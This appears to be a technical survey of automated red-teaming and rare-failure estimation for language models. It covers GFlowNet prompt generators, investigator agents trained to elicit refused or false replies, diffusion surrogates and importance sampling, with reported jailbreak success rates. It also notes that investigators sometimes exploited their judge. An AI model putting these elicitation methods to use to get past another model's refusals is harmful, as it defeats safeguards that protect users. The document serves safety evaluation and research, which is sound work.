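$$L(x_1,x_2) = \left[\log\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

This requires the generator to write A 1.125 times as often as B, because $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, without anyone having to know the total. Define $f(x) = \log q(x) - \log R(x)$, which is the log error without the constant. The loss is then $(f(x_1) - f(x_2))^2$, and for two independent samples from the generator its average is

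$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)]\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_2)] + \mathbb{E}[f(x_2)^2] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The variance is zero only if $f$ is the same for every prompt the generator can write. Then $q(x)$ is proportional to $R(x)$, and since probabilities sum to one, $q(x) = R(x)/Z$. So the pairwise loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance.

A small loss is much weaker evidence than a loss of zero that a generator samples prompts in proportion to their score. A generator that writes A, B and C equally often has an average loss of 2.04. One that writes B and C once each in ten million prompts, and A the rest of the time, has an average loss of about 0.00009. Its probabilities for B and C are badly wrong, but it almost never writes them, so these errors add little to the average. Kwon and colleagues also train on stored successes, which make up four of the 12 prompts in each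 batch and must differ from one another.

### Filters for noise and gibberish

Comparing two prompts combines the noise in both of their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore any pair whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65 (0.5 on the logarithmic scale). In the example, they would ignore the comparison between A and B but keep A against C and B against C. Those two comparisons still determine how often the generator should produce A relative to B. Without C, nothing would determine that ratio. Kwon and colleagues prove that ignoring pairs leaves the optimum unchanged as long as a chain of the remaining comparisons connects every prompt to every other. They found such chains within their training batches, but note that this doesn't guarantee chains between all possible prompts.

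The second filter screens out gibberish, which safety classifiers may score at 0.2 or 0.3. Without protection against gibberish, training with either the pairwise loss or ordinary trajectory balance produced no successful prompts. Lee and colleagues' reward discourages gibberish by including the base probability $p(x)$. Kwon and colleagues leave $p(x)$ out and instead average the log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens, giving no reward if the average falls below a threshold. This allows a fluent prompt to pass even if it contains one rare name, but blocks strings of random tokens.

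This changes the target so that all prompts that pass the threshold count as equally natural, regardless of how likely anyone is to write them. There are also far more long prompts than short ones, so exact sampling would strongly favour long prompts. The trained generator did produce longer and more complicated prompts than the older GFlowNet.

### From 17 distinct prompts to 134

Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each generator and counted a prompt as successful if its average score over five replies was above 0.5. They then embedded the successful prompts, grouped them greedily with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and counted each group as one "unique" prompt. The model under test was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the results are averages over three runs.

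| Method | Success | Unique successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 2.5% | 21.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 3.0 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger generator not retrained for this model | 7.4% | 75.3 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 17.7 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 |

The new method found over seven times as many groups as the older GFlowNet at nearly the same success rate. It still produced similar prompts, with about 950 successes in 134 groups, or an average of about seven per group. Almost all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were in groups of their own, but it had only about 75 successes.

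The improvement is large under both grouping methods, though its size varies. The greedy procedure gave 107 groups, against 15 for the older GFlowNet, and a density-based method gave 81 against 18. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from exploiting one classifier, because when a different one judged the replies, the success rate was 93.6% with 107 groups.

The new method's prompts were also useful for safety training. After training on them, the model failed on only 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's prompts, whereas a model trained on the older prompts still failed on 22.5% of the new ones.

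Kwon and colleagues also tested which parts of the method were responsible:

| Version | Success | Unique successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constant, reward includes $p(x)$ | not given | 14 |
| Learned constant, fluency threshold | 85.8% | 67 |
| Batch average as the constant, fluency threshold | 91.4% | 106 |
| Pairwise loss, fluency threshold | 82.9% | 108 |
| Pairwise loss, fluency threshold and noise filter | 92.2% | 121 |

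Replacing $p(x)$ with the threshold made the largest proportional difference, and removing the learned constant also helped. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise loss alone is no better than a batch average, but they value it because it makes the noise filter possible.

The two losses differ only by a factor of two, because averaging the squared differences over all pairs in a batch gives twice the batch's variance. But their success rates differ by 8.5 percentage points, probably because of variation between runs. The noise filter adds 13 unique prompts, which is about the standard deviation between the three runs of the full method, so the evidence for the filter is fairly weak.

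Counting groups doesn't test whether the generator writes prompts in proportion to their scores. Kwon and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four peaks, where the right proportions are known. The pairwise loss covered the peaks better than ordinary trajectory balance. Kwon and colleagues say that finding many different high-scoring modes matters more for test prompts than matching the whole distribution perfectly.

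The 92% success rate suggests that the generator does not sample exactly in proportion to the score. Suppose one fluent prompt in a million works reliably and the classifier gives each of the others a score of 0.001. The failures would have so much more total score than the successes that a generator sampling in exact proportion would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. To reach 92%, it would need a target that favours high-scoring prompts much more strongly, or it would have to miss most of the low-scoring ones.

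## Sampling prompts backwards from a behaviour

If a model has just invented a citation, what did the user probably ask? To answer this, a tester has to work backwards from a reply to the prompts that could have led to it. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model under test answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each prompt given the reply:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,P(y \mid x)}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

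This is the posterior distribution discussed earlier with AdvPrompter, and GFlowNet training is one way to approximate it. If any reply that shows the behaviour counts, $r(x)$ replaces $P(y \mid x)$, which gives the tilted distribution at $b=1$. In the toy citation example, 42% of invented citations follow a request for recent papers, but only 4% follow the contorted request, even though it is the question most likely to produce an invented citation.

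A model that only continues text doesn't provide this distribution directly. As with any tilted distribution, the constant $p(y)$ is a sum over all possible prompts, and the right probabilities for a prompt's first word depend on the reply that comes later. Putting the reply first and letting the model continue doesn't help, because that produces text that tends to come *after* such a reply.

The supervised generator in the Gopher experiment learned from prompts found by *rejection sampling*, which is slow but exact. The tester draws prompts from $p$ and keeps those whose reply shows the behaviour. This takes about five prompts per success in the toy example, but 100,000 if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies.

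### Resampling partial texts

Rejection sampling spends most of its effort on finishing texts that were never likely to succeed. *Sequential Monte Carlo* writes many texts in parallel and drops the unpromising ones early. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for language models, a *twist function* estimates how promising a partial text is. Ideally, it equals the average final score over all the ways the base model might complete the text:

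$$\psi(x_1,\dots,x_k) = \sum_{x_{k+1},\dots,x_T} p(x_{k+1},\dots,x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_k)\; r(x).$$

The program then repeats three steps:

1. Extend every partial text by one token, drawn from the base model.
2. Give each text a weight equal to its new twist value divided by its previous one. At the last token, use the real score instead of the new twist value.
3. Draw a new set of the same size from the weighted texts, with replacement, so that promising texts get copied and others disappear.

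Suppose 100 partial questions are split evenly between "Which recent papers" and "Which founding papers", with expected scores of 0.3 and 0.1. After resampling, about 75 ask for recent papers, which is the correct share under the target distribution. If the empty text has a twist value of 1, the average weight is 0.2, which is the overall probability of an invented citation. In general, the product of the average weights across all steps is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, even if the twist function is poor.

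The exact twist function is infeasible to compute, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. If the network wrongly gives an opening an expected score near zero, the sampler may drop every text with that opening, and later reweighting cannot recover them. They therefore minimise the mass-covering KL divergence at every text length, which they call contrastive twist learning.

The twist function can also adjust the next-token probabilities, which makes the texts more likely to show the target behaviour before any resampling. Zhao and colleagues tested this on children's stories from a small model, looking for rare ones that a classifier rated over 99% likely to be toxic. Getting one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Resampling the base model's partial stories came close to the target distribution if the program ran enough stories in parallel.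 Adjusting the token probabilities required far fewer parallel stories, and resampling then made no difference.

### Measuring what a generator misses

An estimate of $Z$ is useful for checking any generator, however its developers trained it. The two KL divergences from the target are

$$D(q\,\|\,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,r(x)}\right] + \log Z,$$

$$D(t\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim t}\left[\log\frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{q(x)}\right] - \log Z.$$

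Suppose a generator reproduces the right proportions within one half of the target, but writes prompts from the other half only once in a million. For nearly every prompt it writes, $q(x)/[p(x)\,r(x)]$ is the same number, so comparing its prompts with one another, as the pairwise loss does, reveals almost nothing. With the right value of $Z$, the mode-seeking divergence is 0.69. The mass-covering divergence, which averages over samples from the target, is 6.2, making the omission much more obvious.

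Zhao and colleagues bound $\log Z$ from below and above. The logarithm of the ordinary estimate is too low on average, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, they include one exact sample from the target among the texts and keep a copy of it through every resampling, which makes the logarithm too high on average. Both bounds approach $\log Z$ as the number of parallel texts grows. A small gap between them also shows that the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target is small in both directions.

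One of their tests, infilling, is the inverse problem itself. Given 10 tokens of text, the program has to sample the 15 tokens that came before. Exact samples take very little compute. If the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the posterior given the last 10. But this method doesn't let anyone choose the last 10 in advance.

The table compares three training methods on infilling and on stories weighted by their probability of being toxic. Lower values are better.

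| Method | Toxic stories, mode-seeking | Toxic stories, mass-covering | Infilling, mode-seeking | Infilling, mass-covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

PPO minimises the mode-seeking divergence, while the other two methods minimise mass-covering ones. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest mode-seeking divergence of the three and the highest mass-covering divergence, though the differences were small. On infilling, its mass-covering divergence was almost three times that of the policy-gradient method, which learned from exact samples while PPO learned only from its own output. PPO evidently gave far too little probability to part of the target, which a success rate would not have revealed.

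*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-way check on a much larger scale. The researchers drew 50 million replies to each of 20 user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and selected those with features that a text pattern can detect, such as profanity or Chinese characters. The selected replies are exact samples from the posterior over *replies* to a fixed prompt, for behaviours with probabilities from about one in ten to one in 100,000. The benchmark has 21 such tasks, and the methods being tested get only a yes-or-no label for each reply.

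The simplest training method, fine-tuning on exact samples found by rejection, generally worked best. With the same amount of compute, contrastive twist learning, GFlowNet training and the policy-gradient methods nearly always had higher divergences in both directions, usually because they found too few examples to learn from on the rarest tasks. Choosing a good instruction for the model took far less compute, but the results soon stopped improving.

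In one task, profanity appeared about once in 18,000 replies. Fine-tuning reached a mass-covering divergence of 3.1 after 3.7 million model runs, while a chosen instruction got no lower than 25.1 after 19,000. A divergence of 25 means the sampler gives a typical real example a probability about 70 billion times too low. Exact samples are evidently good training data, but finding them takes too many model runs when the behaviour is rare.

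### Investigator agents

As infilling shows, exact samples are easy to draw when the reply isn't chosen in advance. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their investigator is a language model that reads a desired reply and writes a prompt for it. In most of the experiments, Llama-3.1 8B was both the model under test and the starting point for the investigator.

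Training has three stages. In the first, the model under test responds to ordinary prompts, and the investigator learns to predict each prompt from its reply. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a million 64-token passages of web text as prompts and the model's greedy continuations as replies, so their investigator learns which passages have a given reply $y$ as their greedy continuation. If the continuations were random samples, a perfect investigator would sample exactly from $p(x \mid y)$, where the prior $p(x)$ is the distribution of web passages.

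The first stage produced prompts on the right topic, but they seldom made the exact target text likely enough. The second stage therefore uses *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. The investigator writes several prompts for each target, and training favours whichever prompt in a pair makes the target more probable. DPO approximately maximises a reward with a KL penalty, and it led to the usual loss of variety. Some investigators mostly learned to ask the model to repeat the target text.

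The third stage trains more investigators, each of which avoids what the earlier ones do. It is a form of the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, a 1956 method that builds up a solution by averaging the answers to a series of simpler problems. Each new investigator starts from the supervised one and trains by DPO with the reward

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar q(x \mid y),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average distribution of the investigators so far. Suppose a request for repetition gives the target a log-probability of −1, and a different prompt gives it −3. The request for repetition would normally win. But if the earlier investigators write the two prompts with log-probabilities of −10 and −30, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the request for repetition earns 4 and the other prompt earns 12.

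Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 continuations of web text. The score is the log-probability of the target, and the "best" column shows the highest score among several prompts for each target.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First (plain DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
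| Third | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the score but cut the entropy by more than half. Combining four investigators more than made up for the loss. The best prompt for each target improved even though the average prompt got worse, probably because different targets need different strategies. The second investigator tended to open with a table of facts, and the third with text that led naturally into the target. The combined entropy in the table is exactly the average of the four separate values. It probably understates the variety, because a mixture of investigators that write different prompts has a higher entropy than their average.

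The results were similar for 50 requests that the model should refuse. The share that succeeded within 25 tries rose from 42% with supervised training to 98% with DPO, and stayed at 98% for the combined investigators. Entropy was 0.333 with supervised training, 0.299 with DPO and 2.079 for the combined investigators.

More variety does not necessarily bring the prompts closer to the posterior, though. The full objective adds $\beta_1$ times the investigator's entropy and $\beta_2$ times the average of $\log p(x)$ to the average score. Its optimum is proportional to

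$$P(y \mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\; p(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1},$$

which is the posterior if both weights are 1. The web-text experiment used 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose two prompts elicit the target equally well and one is a million times as common as the other. It should then appear a million times as often in samples from the posterior, but at this optimum it appears only 10 times as often.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ equals $\beta_1 - \beta_2$, so the penalty is zero at the posterior's settings. The step that restores variety does it by aiming at a flatter distribution than the posterior, although Li and colleagues describe their investigators as emulating the posterior.

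### Behaviours defined by a description

Testers seldom care about one exact reply, so Li and colleagues also trained investigators for behaviours defined by a written description. One investigator writes a reply that fits the description, and a second writes a prompt for that reply. If each sampled exactly from its own posterior, the two together would sample prompts from the posterior given the behaviour. In an early experiment, a single investigator trained directly against the judge did no better than one trained by supervised learning.

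One test covered 3,600 common misconceptions that the model had to endorse, and another covered 3,804 descriptions of behaviour from a psychiatric manual. The figures are success rates within 25 tries.

| Investigator | Misconceptions | Psychiatric descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| First (plain DPO) | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All three combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

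Most of the success came from the reversed pairs, and the Frank–Wolfe stage added little. When the researchers pooled 25 tries from each of three investigators, success on misconceptions rose to 93%. They attribute the rise to the investigators' different strategies, but tripling the number of tries would have helped anyway, and they don't report the success rate for 75 tries from a single investigator.

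Some of the prompts were questions a person might ask, such as one about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke bulls. The model replied that the cape's colour helps trigger the bull's instinct to attack, which is a myth. Other successes are less convincing. In one prompt, the speaker described turning into a vampire after a bite, and the model played along, which counted as endorsing a false belief. For the psychiatric descriptions, investigators asked the model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who can't throw things away. A reply in that voice fits the description, but it mainly shows that the model follows writing instructions.

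Li and colleagues acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited the judge. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with other search methods in *WeirdChat*. An early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on skin as encouraging self-harm. They revised each description until the judge consistently agreed with human reviewers, and compiled over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. Some of these behaviours appear in 1% of replies to the relevant prompts and others in nearly all of them, but these rates don't measure how often users send such prompts.

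Rare behaviours are also hard to learn from, because almost no prompts earn a reward. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on related work, describes a smoother reward. It is a lower bound on the model's propensity for the behaviour, calculated using samples from a separate model.

### Models of prompts and replies together

Investigators need special training to work backwards. A model that has learned the joint distribution of prompts and replies, $p(x,y)$, doesn't, because

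$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)},$$

and some such models can sample in either direction. Diffusion language models are one example, since they don't have to write from left to right.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) analyses how many samples this approach needs. The joint model acts as a *surrogate* for the model under test. If a prompt drawn from the surrogate succeeds with probability $a$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent prompts succeeds is

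$$1-(1-a)^N.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $N = 60$, this is 95%. In the paper's experiments, prompts sampled this way often worked on models that were not used to generate them.

The formula holds for one behaviour at a time. As with AdvPrompter's instructions, $a$ may be zero for some behaviours, and more samples won't help with those.

The paper also explains why $a$ might be large enough. Both models learn from overlapping text, so they should largely agree on which prompts lead to which replies. More precisely, the surrogate's prompts for a given reply and the replies of the model under test should both be close to those of some shared reference distribution. Safety training changes many of the replies, but the agreement has to hold only for prompts that still succeed. If safety training leaves fewer of those prompts, $a$ shrinks and the tester needs more samples.

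Samples can elicit a behaviour without being representative of the prompts that lead to it in the model under test. Suppose that, in the surrogate's training text, requests for founding papers are nine times as common as requests on narrow subtopics, and that both lead to invented citations equally often. When the surrogate works backwards from an invented citation, 90% of the prompts it writes will be requests for founding papers. Suppose also that the model under test invents a citation for 1% of those requests and for 50% of requests on narrow subtopics. Sixty samples will then have a 97% chance of eliciting at least one invented citation. But if users ask in the same nine-to-one ratio, requests on narrow subtopics will lead to 85% of the model's invented citations while making up only 10% of the samples.

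### Whose prompts does the base distribution describe?

Even an exact sampler's results depend on the choice of $p(x)$. In the toy example, requests on a narrow subtopic make up 9% of questions and account for 25% of invented citations. If the four kinds of question instead made up 20%, 30%, 45% and 5% of what users ask, requests on a narrow subtopic would account for 63% of invented citations, with no change in the model under test.

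An investigator's $p(x)$ comes largely from the prompts in the first stage of training. In the refusal experiments, Li and colleagues used WildChat, which contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They also tried UltraChat, whose prompts are synthetic. Both versions of the investigator succeeded on all 50 requests with Llama-3.1 8B. When the researchers sent the prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 26% with WildChat and zero with UltraChat. They note that WildChat may contain attacks written by people, which could explain part of the difference.

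Xun and colleagues suggest using a language model that simulates users as the source of $p(x)$. The choice of simulator then matters a lot. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics conversations when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when a model trained to imitate real users did. A chatbot playing a user evidently writes clearer and more direct prompts than people do.

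WildChat is closer to real use, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and its users chose to take part. OpenAI used WildChat to predict how often three of its later models misbehaved in production, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average.

Researchers can also train a generator on WildChat or give it many examples. According to *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, this made single prompts harder to tell from real ones. But it did not make an automated auditor's whole conversations more realistic, apparently because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations were unnaturally structured. Samples from a posterior can be correct without resembling ordinary use, though. If a failure mostly follows unusual requests, an exact sampler will mostly produce unusual requests, and a test that compares them with the average user's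 prompt would wrongly penalise it.

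## Estimating how often a model fails

A sampler that works backwards from a failure shows which prompts lead to it. It doesn't show how often users will run into the failure, which a developer needs to know before releasing a model. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of prompts that users send, the failure rate is

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x),$$

which is also the constant $Z$ of the tilted distribution at $b=1$. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw prompts from $p$ and count the failures. For a failure that occurs once in 2,000 prompts, it takes about 200,000 prompts to bring the standard error down to 10% of the rate.

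### Correcting for the choice of prompts

*Importance sampling* can manage with fewer prompts. It draws them from a generator $q$ that writes failing prompts more often than users do, then weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the reply to prompt $x_i$ shows the failure and 0 otherwise. If the generator writes a prompt 50 times as often as users do, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The factor $q$ cancels in the average, which leaves $\mu$.

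In the toy citation example, questions from the tilted distribution at $b=1$ led to an invented citation 35% of the time, although the right rate was 21%. The weights remove the difference:

| Question | Share of tilted test set | Failure rate | Weight $p/q$ | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding papers | 28.1% | 10% | 2.14 | 6.00% |
| Recent papers | 42.2% | 30% | 0.71 | 9.00% |
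| Narrow subtopic | 25.3% | 60% | 0.36 | 5.40% |
| Contorted request | 4.4% | 95% | 0.22 | 0.95% |
| Total | 100% | | | 21.35% |

To calculate the weights, the tester needs each prompt's probability under both distributions. If a language model samples the prompts, the product formula gives $q(x)$. A search such as EPO returns prompts without these probabilities. Discarding duplicates or unsuccessful prompts also changes $q$ in ways that are hard to calculate. A generator that keeps changing during training is less of a problem, because the tester can record each prompt's probability when it is generated.

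The generator must also be able to write every prompt that users might send and that might make the model fail. Ordinary sampling settings can violate this condition by cutting off the least likely tokens at each step. The generator then never writes a prompt that contains a removed token in that position, and the estimate leaves out any failures those prompts cause.

### Why a missing kind of failure stays hidden

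Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. One in 10,000 user prompts causes type A, and four in 10,000 cause type B. The model always fails on these prompts, so its true failure rate is 0.0005.

Now suppose a generator writes only type A prompts, in the right proportions. Every prompt fails and has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 0.0001, a fifth of the true rate. A second run gives the same estimate, as does a run with a million prompts. Every run misses the failures outside type A, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

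A generator that writes type B very rarely is nearly as bad. The following table covers runs of 1,000 prompts in which the generator writes only failing prompts, in the right proportions within each type.

| Type B's share of the generator's prompts | True standard error, relative to $\mu$ | Chance that a run contains no type B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the right share) | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 0% |
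| 1% | 25% | 0.004% |
| One in a million | 2,530% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the estimate is right on average only because about one run in 1,000 contains a type B prompt, whose weight of 400 raises that run's estimate to about 40%. The other 999 runs give 0.0001 and show no sign of error. This generator is much worse than plain sampling from $p$, which would have a standard error of 141% with the same number of prompts.

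Yang and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two sources of error. They study a model's random replies to one fixed prompt, but the formula also holds for prompts that either always or never fail:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{\chi^2}{s}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the share of the generator's prompts that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the generator's distribution over failing prompts is from the users'. Training a generator only to find failures shrinks the first term but can make the second very large. The tester can't reliably measure $\chi^2$ from the generator's own prompts, because the largest contributions come from failing prompts that the generator rarely produces.

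Engineers had already analysed this problem for safety-critical systems in general. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) gives an example with two regions of failure and proves that, when the sampler is designed around one of them, the estimate can settle far below the true rate while the measured error looks small. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives a symmetric example with four regions, where the estimate from a sampler aimed at one region settles at a quarter of the true rate.

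A popular health check doesn't help. The *effective sample size* compares the weights $w_i$ with one another:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It is 1 when all the weights are equal, as they are for the generator that writes only type A. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler that scored 0.99 even though it missed 87% of its target. Xu also points out that detecting a gap is easier than repairing it, because one example from the missing region is enough to reveal the gap. Xu's method finds such examples using gradients of a continuous target, which text doesn't have, but prompt search could look for them instead. If a search or a human tester finds one type B prompt, the tester can check its probability under $q$ and see that it is far too low. Finding no such prompt proves little, since Xu shows that no finite number of checks can rule out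 a missing region.

Another safeguard is to mix some ordinary prompts into the generator's output. If 10% of the prompts come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10, and the support condition holds. But with the generator that writes only type A, 96% of runs of 1,000 prompts would still contain no type B and give an estimate of about 0.0001. Nearly all the other runs would give about 0.01, which is 20 times too high. Finding type B takes ten times as many prompts as it does with plain sampling, because only a tenth of them come from $p$.

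### Failures that cluster

Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated among prompts that a generator can learn to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under $p$. A version counted as a failure if the majority answer among several replies was wrong. The generator began by choosing names and numbers at random, then learned to favour those that appeared in failures. In its final version, between 10% and 50% of the prompts were ordinary ones.

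The failures clustered strongly. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, importance sampling matched the precision of plain sampling with 156 times fewer runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. That reduction was exceptional; with 10% ordinary prompts, the other tests ranged from no reduction to about 17 times fewer runs.

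The precise estimates also showed differences between models that ordinary accuracy scores would not. On one template where three models exceeded 99.9% accuracy, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%.

Kim and colleagues report only settings in which the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated runs. They could check this because each template had few enough versions for them to calculate a very accurate reference rate. A tester working with open-ended prompts has no such reference rate, so they can't screen out the settings that miss some of the failures.

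### The Alignment Research Center's comparison

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether it was possible to estimate the probability of a failure without first finding a prompt that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two importance-sampling methods with two that extrapolate from a model's internal activations.

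The task was to estimate how often a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method roughly 65,000 model runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually not produce the target even once.

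Both importance-sampling methods try to raise the target's *logit*, the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position would raise the logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. It treats the positions as independent. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) draws whole prompts from

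$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/b},$$

where $M(x)$ is the target's logit. This is the tilted distribution with the logit as the reward. MHIS replaces one token at a time, with gradients suggesting the replacements, as in Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But it accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that make it visit prompts in the right proportions in the long run. So the basic step of a prompt search can also serve as part of a sampler.

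The activation-based methods run the model only on ordinary prompts. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the target's logit should be the highest. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different prompts. About 65,000 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

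Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat\mu$ of a true probability $\mu$ with the loss

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \log\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
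| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. MHIS had the lowest loss on the two larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

Importance sampling has a weakness that these scores don't show. Several methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't know those probabilities. They scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that the two importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the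 rarest tokens.

The paper's activation-based method performed best on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on which errors matter more, and a developer checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer one that overestimates.

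The experiment is also very different from testing a chatbot. Users don't send prompts made of independently drawn tokens, and Wu and Hilton accept that a developer could filter out a dangerous single-token output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than the two tested.

ARC remains more interested in activation-based methods because importance sampling has to find a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

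### Forecasting from the largest scores

Jones and colleagues avoid the search for rare failures by extrapolating from a small sample of prompts. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $r(x)$, convert it to

$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log r(x)),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. The line relates $\psi$ to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line of this kind for the tails of many distributions.

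Suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ for the top one in 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for the top one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the top one in 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the top one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts might therefore show no failures even when the forecast from it predicts some at a larger scale.

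In the main experiments, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast results for tens of thousands of others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific reply or keyword, which takes little compute. To compare with fitting a line to the top ten scores, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

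| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes very wrong, as one would expect when the whole line is fitted to ten prompts. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, so its errors were more often overestimates, which are the more cautious kind.

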